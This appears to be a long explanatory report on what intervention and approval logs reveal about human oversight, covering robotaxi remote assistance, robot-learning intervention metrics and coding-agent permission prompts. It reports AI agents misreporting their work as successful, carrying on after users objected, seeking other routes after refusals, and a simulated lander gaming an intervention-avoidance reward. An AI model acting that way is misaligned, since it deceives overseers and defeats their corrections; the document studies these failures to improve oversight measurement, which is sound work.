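Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations in which its vehicles would go wrong without help. The vehicles ask for help in 600 of them, and staff answer 98% of those requests in time and 97% of those answered in time correctly. Remote assistance then prevents 57% of the mistakes. The company could truthfully advertise that its staff are 97% accurate, although 430 situations still go wrong, including 400 in which the vehicles never ask for help.

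Wrong answers can also cause mistakes. If the same vehicles send 9,000 more questions in situations they would have handled correctly alone, and act on a wrong answer to 1% of them, remote assistance causes 90 new mistakes while preventing 570. A company that sets its vehicles to send questions more often has to check that the extra questions prevent more mistakes than they cause.

### The school bus in Austin

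On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, because of a wrong answer from remote assistance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus was picking up children, and its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo vehicle, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

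The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

The vehicle had behaved correctly until it received the assistant's answer. Without remote assistance, it might have stayed where it was until the bus moved off. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, so it isn't clear why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

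Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a good explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, while Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The bus's stop arms were out both when the vehicle stopped and when it drove on, so a slightly old picture should have shown them too. A poor camera view or a hasty answer would fit the facts better, but the published account contains no direct evidence of either.

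The event also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A vehicle can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. The answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the vehicle asks when its own information is in doubt. In this case the vehicle broke the law, although its sensors could still have stopped it from hitting a child they detected.

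If the same thing had happened in California, most of the state's records would have missed it:

| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Disengagement report, under the old rule | No entry, because nobody deactivated the autonomous mode |
| System-failure report, under the 2026 rule | No entry, because there was no test driver to take over |
| Immobilization report | No entry, because the vehicle drove on by itself |
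| Crash report | No entry |
| Company's remote assistance log | A question, the answer "No" and a vehicle that continued its trip |
| Bus camera | A vehicle illegally passing the bus, but not the question or the answer |

The company's log alone could make the exchange look like a success. Motional, for example, judges its remote assistants partly by whether they complete a request and how long they take, and one who quickly gave the wrong answer could do well on both. An analyst needs the camera footage to see that the answer was wrong, as well as the log, which shows that a person was involved.

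### Who found the other incidents

Waymo found through its own monitoring what it later identified as the first of the school bus events, on 22 September 2025. The vehicle had slowed to 5 miles per hour and then driven on, and nobody had issued a citation. But media reports prompted the federal investigation in October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, had documented 19 illegal passes by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations related to the software fault. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts passes in a single district and the second counts citations with a particular cause. If Waymo and the district matched their lists event by event, the overlap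 could help estimate how many passes both had missed.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator knew of had happened after that month. The regulator is now examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The January event is one reason to separate the causes, because a software update can't fully correct a person's wrong answer. Without the assistance logs, an outsider can't tell how many of the other vehicles had also requested assistance.

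### Did remote staff play a part on the freeways?

The same uncertainty applies to a more recent case. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. It said the vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones and called this an imminent hazard to public safety, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Three vehicles had entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. A day later, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

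In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The public accounts of these incidents don't mention remote staff, but they also omit whether the vehicles asked for help, so they don't rule out a role for remote staff. The closest evidence of such a role comes from earlier incidents.

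NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Both look like errors the software made with high confidence. The remedy included better recognition of construction zones and "more Remote Assistance capability" for vehicles that had already entered one.

Remote staff might help such a vehicle leave safely, but they can't keep it out if they learn of the problem only after it has entered. To judge their part in the November incidents, an investigator would need to know when each vehicle entered the zone, requested help or triggered an alert, and received a response. If no request or alert came before entry, the failure was in how problems are detected, and retraining the remote staff wouldn't fix it.

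### Checking the answers

Companies review their remote staff. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and samples events for quality checks. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry standard. None of the seven letters gives the share of answers that were wrong.

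A random audit needs to be large to find rare errors. If assistants answer one question in 1,000 wrongly, a reviewer who checks 300 answers has a 74% chance of finding no errors. The reviewer would need to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Many of those answers might concern cabin cleanliness, so the company should sample the dangerous types of question more heavily and report an error rate for each type. Reviewers also need better evidence than the assistant had, such as a second camera angle.

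Planted failures are easier to use in remote assistance than in a moving car. A company could insert a recorded scene into an assistant's queue, as airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images, and no vehicle would act on the answer. Waymo already trains assistants with recordings of real events. A test on school buses should include some buses with inactive signals, to identify assistants who always answer "Yes". Such tests would be a good measure of how well staff answer, but they wouldn't cover vehicles that failed to request help.

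### When every vehicle asks at once

Even accurate staff are of little use if a vehicle has to wait too long for them. The average number of assistants who are busy is:

staff busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

In an illustrative fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends two requests for help an hour, and each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds. The fleet's 6,000 requests create 50 hours of work every hour, so 50 staff are busy on average. If the requests are independent, a company with 70 staff would have too few well under 1% of the time.

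Doubling the requests would require 100 assistants, and the company has only 70. Suppose that vehicles wait where they are until an assistant answers. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each vehicle asks once every 15 minutes of driving, 2,100 moving vehicles generate that many requests. The queue would therefore grow until about 900 vehicles, or 30% of the fleet, were standing still. Each request would take more than six minutes to resolve, including the 30 seconds that an assistant would still need to handle it.

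Trouble in one city could double the load. If 1,000 of the vehicles were in that city and began sending eight requests an hour each, while the other 2,000 continued at their usual rate, the fleet would generate the same 12,000 requests an hour. If the cities shared a pool of assistants, vehicles in other cities would have to wait too.

Waymo's 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had this kind of shared cause, because the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights at many junctions at once. The California State Assembly adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have vehicles moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The city's mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the vehicles leave the streets.

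These figures show that the company struggled to answer the phone, but not how long vehicles waited for remote assistants or how many of the 1,593 stops involved a request. They still illustrate why an average waiting time is a poor measure. If Waymo had answered the other 30 calls after one minute each, the average wait would have been only 2.7 minutes. A company should report its longest waits and the largest number of vehicles waiting at once, as well as its performance on an ordinary day.

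### The number that companies would not disclose

Senator Markey asked all seven companies how often vehicles use remote assistance, and how often a person's input changes what the vehicle plans to do. None of them disclosed a rate. Their letters gave various reasons:

| Company | Reason for not giving a rate |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies don't measure it in a standard way, and the figures are confidential |
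| Motional | None stated |
| Nuro | Details could compromise security or privacy, or disclose proprietary information |
| Tesla | Some answers would reveal trade secrets and confidential practices |
| Waymo | The raw number isn't material to how well the system performs, and competitors could learn about its engineering progress |
| Zoox | None stated |

Waymo and May Mobility's concern about comparisons is reasonable, because a vehicle that rarely requests help may be very capable or may fail to recognize when it needs help. If the public ranked companies by miles per request, companies could improve their scores by making their vehicles request help less readily, a problem that disengagement rankings shared.

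This is a better argument for publishing more figures than for publishing none. Without the number of requests, a reader who learns of one wrong answer in Austin can't tell whether it was one in a thousand or one in a million. Waymo's staffing figures give only an upper limit on that number, and the true number could be far lower. If 70 assistants answered 30-second requests without a break, they would answer about 1.4 million a week, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives.

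Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, which it presents as a sign of progress. These percentages alone don't show whether total interactions fell or rose. If there were 100 interactions in 2022 and the 10 unrelated to obstacles stayed constant, the total has fallen to about 11. If the 90 about obstacles stayed constant instead, the total has risen to 1,500. A fall is more plausible because Motional credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, but only a count of interactions per mile could confirm it.

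Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo declined to answer on 17 February 2026, citing confidentiality. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the wrong answer in Austin.

### California's rules for remote staff

California's 2026 regulations require companies to tell the DMV who their remote assistants are and to train and certify them for their tasks. The assistants must be able to immobilize a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. If a company uses remote drivers, it must also tell the DMV which driving tasks they may perform and in what circumstances.

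Both groups need a valid driving licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts, so companies can employ staff abroad. Senator Markey's office objects that road rules differ between countries. The Austin case involved a single error by someone in Michigan, which is no evidence about how staff in the Philippines compare. A company could compare staff in the two places by giving them the same recorded scenes.

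Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, while remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. The 53-minute hold would clearly have violated that standard.

The State Assembly's summary of the rules lists no similar deadline for answering a vehicle's request for assistance. None of the four reports that replaced disengagement reports includes the number of requests, how long vehicles waited or how many answers were wrong, so the DMV would have to ask a company for its logs to learn how well its remote staff were doing.

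## Using intervention logs from robots and remotely driven cars

Robotaxi companies declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, but robotics researchers routinely publish intervention counts. Researchers count interventions in several ways, and which robot looks better can depend on the method.

Suppose two warehouse robots each work an eight-hour shift. Robot A packs 240 boxes, and its supervisor intervenes 24 times for half a minute each. Robot B packs 80 boxes, and its supervisor intervenes 12 times for four minutes each.

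| | Robot A | Robot B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between interventions | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | B |
| Interventions per box | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| Share of the shift under human control | 2.5% | 10% | A |

None of these measures includes the time a person needs to turn from other work to the robot and back again. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include it in their definition of the burden on a supervisor:

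burden = interventions × (switching time + average length of an intervention)

If switching takes one minute, Robot A takes up 36 minutes of its supervisor's shift and Robot B takes up 60. If switching takes five minutes, A takes up 132 minutes and B takes up 108, so B becomes the easier robot to supervise.

The same name can also refer to different measures. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the "intervention rate" is the share of driving time the driver spent overriding the system, not the number of events per mile. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines "neglect tolerance" as the time after a command until the robot's performance drops notably. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) lists other meanings of the term, including the robot's idle time.

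Neglect tolerance is part of a common measure called robot attention demand, the share of time that a person spends interacting with the robot:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect tolerance)

Robot A needs half a minute of help and then works alone for 19.5 minutes, so its attention demand is 2.5%. In theory, one person could look after 40 such robots if they could ignore each one until it needed help. A supervisor who has to notice silent failures can't ignore the robots, so the real demand on their attention may be close to 100%.

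A robot that spends more time in autonomous mode doesn't necessarily perform better. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) found that a larger share of autonomous time was linked to higher scores when the robot controlled mode switching, but found no such link when the person did. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

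### Safety drivers who supervise remote drivers

Vay, a car-sharing company, employs remote drivers who steer its cars from a station with three screens. While a remote driver is in training, a safety driver sits in the car and can override them with the pedals or the steering wheel. The safety driver supervises a person instead of software, but still has to notice mistakes and step in.

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) examines 25 of these remote drivers in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Hans works for Vay. The remote drivers drove 14,292 km, and the study includes 183 interventions by safety drivers. That is 1.28 per 100 km, or about one every three and a half hours. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance variation, is roughly 1.1 to 1.5 per 100 km.

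The intervention rate fell mainly over each driver's first 400 km. The three most common reasons for intervening were reacting too late to other road users or obstacles, leaving the lane, and braking too late for signs and signals. Remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience had 110 interventions for these reasons in 4,133 km, or 2.7 per 100 km. More experienced drivers had 35 in 10,159 km, or 0.34 per 100 km.

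Learning is probably the main reason for such a large drop, but some of it may have other causes. Only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km, and they may have been better than the rest from the start. New drivers also drove more slowly, so they spent longer on each kilometre. The rate fell about sixfold per hour, compared with eightfold per kilometre. If safety drivers watched experienced colleagues less closely, that would also have lowered the rate.

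### What a filtered log leaves out

Hans and Adamy kept only interventions in which the safety driver "appropriately assumed control" after a mistake by the remote driver. This makes sense for designing a training course, but it removes the false alarms that an analyst would need to judge the safety drivers. Without them, a safety driver who also took control 50 times unnecessarily would look the same in the data as one who intervened only when appropriate.

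Like any intervention log, the study's data leave out the mistakes that the safety drivers missed. The study would contain the same 183 interventions whether the drivers had caught 95% of the mistakes that needed intervention and missed about 10, or caught 60% and missed 122.

Appropriate interventions weren't always necessary. Late braking by the newest remote drivers at signs and signals led to 27 interventions. In 25 of them, the driver had already called out the sign or signal but hadn't braked well enough. Some of these drivers might still have stopped in time, and Hans and Adamy say they can't tell whether the mistakes would have become dangerous.

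Their companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), sorts the same interventions by severity. In 104 of the 183, the likely result was a minor traffic violation or another road user having to react without an emergency manoeuvre. Only two involved a significant chance of damage to the car.

Vay's remote drivers announce what they intend to do, so the safety driver can compare their words with the car's movements. Self-driving software may give a safety driver much less warning, so a catch rate measured at Vay might not apply to a self-driving car.

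The companion paper's data on harsh braking might also help find misses. The cars' sensors recorded 558 harsh braking events in 2,644 km, using a threshold of 2.5 m/s², half of California's. Hans and Adamy studied these events as possible warning signs of interventions. Reviewers could also watch the events that happened with a safety driver on board and look for mistakes the driver let pass.

### How a correction becomes training data

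Robotics researchers often collect interventions to improve the robot. They train its policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next action, to imitate the person's corrections. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, describe a simple version for a self-driving car:

1. Engineers train a first policy on recordings of human driving.
2. The policy drives until an expert judges that the car is in an unsafe situation and takes over.
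3. The expert steers back to safety while a computer stores what the car sensed and what the expert did.
4. The expert hands control back to the policy.
5. After several drives, the engineers retrain the policy on the old and new recordings together, then repeat the process.

HG-DAgger adds no training data while the policy is driving, so the policy learns nothing from a failure that the expert misses. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

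*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system for robot arms that also learns from the robot's own actions. Sirius gives the person's corrections half the total weight in training and ignores the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover. Liu and colleagues chose 15 because their operator took about two seconds to react, roughly the time the robot needs for 15 actions. If an operator took four seconds, about 15 bad actions before each takeover would stay in the data as examples to imitate. Each experiment used a single operator, so the right number for other people could be quite different.

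Training data can also be an incomplete record of interventions. *AutoIntervene* (2026) keeps corrections only from successful attempts, so anyone using its data to judge supervisors would miss every intervention that came too late to save the task.

Retraining can also make the number of interventions a worse guide to the number of failures. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot has two faults, and its supervisor catches every slipping grip but only a fifth of the parcels heading for the wrong bin. Retraining on the corrections nearly eliminates the slipping grips, but the robot gets too few examples of the other fault to improve:

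| Per 1,000 parcels | Failures before | Interventions before | Failures after | Interventions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping grip | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong bin | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 55 | 15 |

Interventions fall by 75%, but failures fall by only 45% because the supervisor misses 40 failures both before and after. The share of failures the supervisor catches drops from 60% to 27%, although the supervisor is just as attentive.

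### When the robot asks for help

HG-DAgger and Sirius need a person to watch the robot all the time. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot instead signals for help when a situation is too unfamiliar or too risky. It measures unfamiliarity by comparing the actions that several policies output after being trained on different samples of the data, since these actions tend to differ in new situations. It measures risk by estimating the chance that it will fail to complete the task.

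The user chooses how often the robot should request help, for example in 1% of time steps, and the software sets its thresholds to match. The number of requests therefore depends heavily on how much help the user was willing to give. A much less reliable robot with the same setting might request help about as often.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to place a ring over a cylinder. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions per successful attempt, compared with 1.49 for HG-DAgger. But the person performed 42% of actions with ThriftyDAgger and 17% with HG-DAgger, so the ranking again depends on the measure. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less only if each switch takes longer than about 38 actions.

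A simulated robot can fail without hurting anyone, so the researchers could also test each trained policy both with and without help. Their results make it possible to estimate what a driving log can't provide:

share of failures prevented = 1 − (failure rate with help ÷ failure rate alone)

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, in the table below, are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Failures alone | Failures with help | Share prevented | Interventions per successful attempt |
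|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 43 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 1.15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 27 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 1.35 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 76 of 100 | 3 of 20 | 80% | 4.00 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 52 of 100 | 9 of 20 | 13% | 1.73 |

LazyDAgger used more interventions per successful attempt than ThriftyDAgger but apparently prevented far fewer failures. It may have requested help at the wrong moments or returned control to the robot too soon. These percentages are rough because each method had only 20 assisted attempts. A method with no failures in 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, so ThriftyDAgger might have prevented only about half of the failures.

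The share prevented depends on whether the robot requested help and whether the person's action worked, as well as on whether anybody noticed the failure, so it also isn't quite a catch rate. Companies can't safely make the same comparison with test cars on public roads, because the unassisted drives would include every crash that a safety driver would have prevented.

In a separate experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. When they had to watch all three and decide when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks. When the robots requested help using ThriftyDAgger, they completed an average of 9.2, and the participants also had time to play a card-matching game. Requests for help make better use of one person's time, but like a robotaxi's requests to remote staff, they don't cover failures that the robot doesn't detect.

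*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a software agent that decides when to intervene and makes the correction itself, with a person as backup. In a log from such a system, analysts would have to count the agent's interventions separately from the person's.

### What affects recent intervention counts

Researchers often present a falling intervention rate as evidence that a robot is improving. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA's rate started higher, which its developers attribute to a feature called adaptive rewinding, so it had more room to fall.

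Instructions to operators can by themselves reduce how often they intervene. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a written procedure that tells operators to control the robot fully for the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, they should let it explore until time runs out, and step in earlier only if it goes wrong twice in the same place. An operator following these rules would intervene less after the first few attempts even if the robot had learned nothing.

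Success rates are better evidence that corrections help. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), average success across four tasks rose from 69% without intervention data to 78.5% with ten intervention episodes per task and 90.5% with fifty.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. They tended to take over when the robot's progress had recently stalled or gone backwards. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they took over.

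People may therefore be slow to notice when a robot is making smooth progress towards the wrong result, such as neatly packing the wrong item. The participants' corrections were also worse than full human demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained policy, so an intervention doesn't prove that the person knew the best response.

### When no intervention counts as approval

Some methods also learn from the moments when nobody steps in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that if a person chooses not to intervene, "the robot's actions were already good enough". Their own model of intervention shows why this can be wrong:

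probability of intervening = Φ(value of the person's action − value the person expects from the robot − effort of intervening)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose the person's action would be worth 2 units more than the robot's, and intervening takes 1 unit of effort. The person intervenes with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If intervening takes 3 units of effort instead, the probability drops to 16%. It also drops to 16% if the effort stays at 1 unit but the person wrongly expects the robot to do as well as they would. The robot's mistake is equally bad in all three cases, so a lack of intervention may only mean that the person found intervening hard or trusted the robot too much.

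MILE is designed to estimate the person's expectations from the data, which should help with misplaced trust. Its engineers still have to set the value for effort themselves.

Treating a lack of intervention as approval is especially risky when the robot's only goal is to avoid interventions. *RLIF* (2023) trains a policy using a reward based on when an expert intervenes. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this approach on a simulated lunar lander, with a simulated supervisor that stepped in when the lander descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so its intervention record would have looked excellent even though it never landed.

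Pronovost and colleagues' method also rewards the policy for staying close to an earlier version that had some ability to land, and their lander landed. The method still worked when the simulated supervisor reacted late or missed interventions at random. The researchers didn't test it with people, whose misses are probably less random because they tend to overlook the same subtle faults repeatedly. Reports of intervention counts also need to give the number of tasks the robot completed correctly.

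### A log from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training fleet of up to 96 robots that practised tasks such as packaging phones. After initial training that included human corrections, the robots learned from their own successful attempts. Operators reset the equipment and labelled every attempt as a success or a failure.

These labels capture failures that an intervention log misses, because operators record a failure even when nobody steps in. On phone packaging, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with failures falling from 25 to 2 in 120 test attempts each time. With so few failures, the true failure rate after training could still be about 6%.

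The fleet's technical faults show why exposure matters. A fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. If that figure covers all 96 robots, as the description suggests, each robot had a fault about once every 35 hours. A fleet of ten equally reliable robots would have one about every three and a half hours. Faults took up 1.3% of total robot time, or about 27 minutes per fault.

These figures don't measure how well operators noticed trouble during an attempt, and the operators' labels can be wrong. An operator who sees only the closed box might record a success when the phone inside is scratched. To estimate how often this happens, a company could open a random sample of the boxes labelled as successes.

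## Reading approval and interruption logs from AI agents

A software agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands, sending email or buying things. The program that runs the agent can log every approval, refusal and interruption, so the log is often a fuller record of human supervision than a test car keeps. But like a disengagement report, the log doesn't mark the actions that somebody should have stopped.

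### Four ways to supervise an agent

A user who approves each of an agent's actions does a job similar to that of a remote assistant who approves a robotaxi's plan. The agent waits for the answer, so the user has time to think. But the remote assistant can see the scene around the vehicle, while the user may see very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

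A short command can do much more than its approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

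A user who lets the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong is closer to a safety driver. The main difference is that the user, unlike a safety driver, may not be able to stop the system. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of real incidents, some agents finished consequential actions faster than anyone could have reacted. In 25 of the 42 incidents where intervention failed with less autonomous systems, the system carried on or escalated after the user had objected.

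An agent can also stop and ask a question, much as a car issues a takeover request. A car usually issues the request because it needs help with a situation on the road, but an agent often asks to find out what the user wants, so many of its questions don't indicate a failure.

Finally, a user can review the finished work, like an analyst watching video after a test drive. The analyst is too late to prevent a crash, but the user can still catch faulty code before anyone runs it. If the agent has already sent the email or published the app, the user is too late as well. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent from Lovable, an app-building service, that reversed an access check so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

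### Do experienced users monitor agents better?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it stops because it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
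|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggested that experienced users may interrupt more often because they are engaged in "active monitoring" and have better instincts for when to intervene.

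The first half of this explanation is plausible, but it weakens the second half. Automatic approval removes the prompts at which a user could refuse an action, so a user who objects has to interrupt. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If all sessions have the same number of turns, raising automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is unlikely, but a narrower one could explain part of the rise even if no user became better at monitoring.

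The experienced users may also have differed from other newcomers from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then, when automatic approval passed 40%, had averaged about five a day. If these heavy users were a quarter of newcomers and had always interrupted 9% of turns, while everyone else interrupted 3.7% and eventually left, the average would still rise from 5% to 9%. Following the same people over time would show whether they learned to interrupt more often or had done so from the start.

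Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, as Anthropic acknowledged. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, estimated that the value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It also found that the agent took about 12 actions per prompt for people who seemed expert at their task, compared with five for novices. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the product, but if the two groups in the February study had these same action counts, interruptions would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they nearly doubled per turn.

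Many interruptions don't involve a failure at all. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

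Only the first two rows clearly include problems with the agent's work, and the first also includes information the user forgot to supply. The log records the same entry when a user changes their mind mid-task as when a user catches a dangerous mistake.

An experiment with 36 people gives more direct evidence on experience. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in an agent's code and found no link between people's experience with agents and how many defects they resolved. Programming skill did matter, as beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience with agents, but it doesn't support the idea that using them a lot makes someone a good monitor.

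Anthropic also reported that its own employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent failed less or that employees noticed fewer of its failures. The higher success rate suggests that it failed less, because unnoticed failures should have lowered that rate. This isn't conclusive, since Claude judged whether tasks had succeeded and could have counted work with a hidden defect as a success. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions.

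### Corrections that come after the agent stops

An interruption rate also leaves out most of the objections users make. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. Most users apparently wait until the agent has stopped before objecting.

Tang and colleagues used these complaints to study failures in 20,574 real coding sessions. They found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by reporting success when the task wasn't done. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary could easily miss a misreported failure.

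The researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation. They excluded failures that the developer didn't notice or fixed by hand without comment. Their count, like a count of disengagements, therefore can't be used to calculate the share of failures that people caught.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers and small teams. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, auto mode uses a separate AI model, the classifier, to check actions and block those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this system with human approval. The company was justifying a decision about its own product, so the design of the comparison needs careful examination.

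Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

The approval rate can't show how many harmful actions people catch. Suppose that users see 1,000 prompts, reject 30, and that 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful. All of these outcomes fit the log:

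| Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 25 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.0% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these prompts, so a high approval rate alone does not indicate carelessness. The rise from 93% to 97% may have occurred because users grew more tired of prompts or because the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

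The log also leaves out actions that Claude Code took without prompting the user. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. These choices are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although some users may just have decided that their project was safe to experiment on.

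*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also points out that agents look for another way to do a task after a refusal. The log could therefore show several rejections for one objection, or a single rejection even though the agent went on to cause the same harm by other means.

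Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of its individual actions. Anthropic took this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but people can also reject a safe plan because they want something different. In Anthropic's June study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it, so one would expect them to object more to plans than to individual actions.

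### One dangerous command per session

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Each tester saw only one of these planted failures, so none could learn to expect them.

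Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands (95% interval of about 12% to 16%), while the classifier caught 89%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

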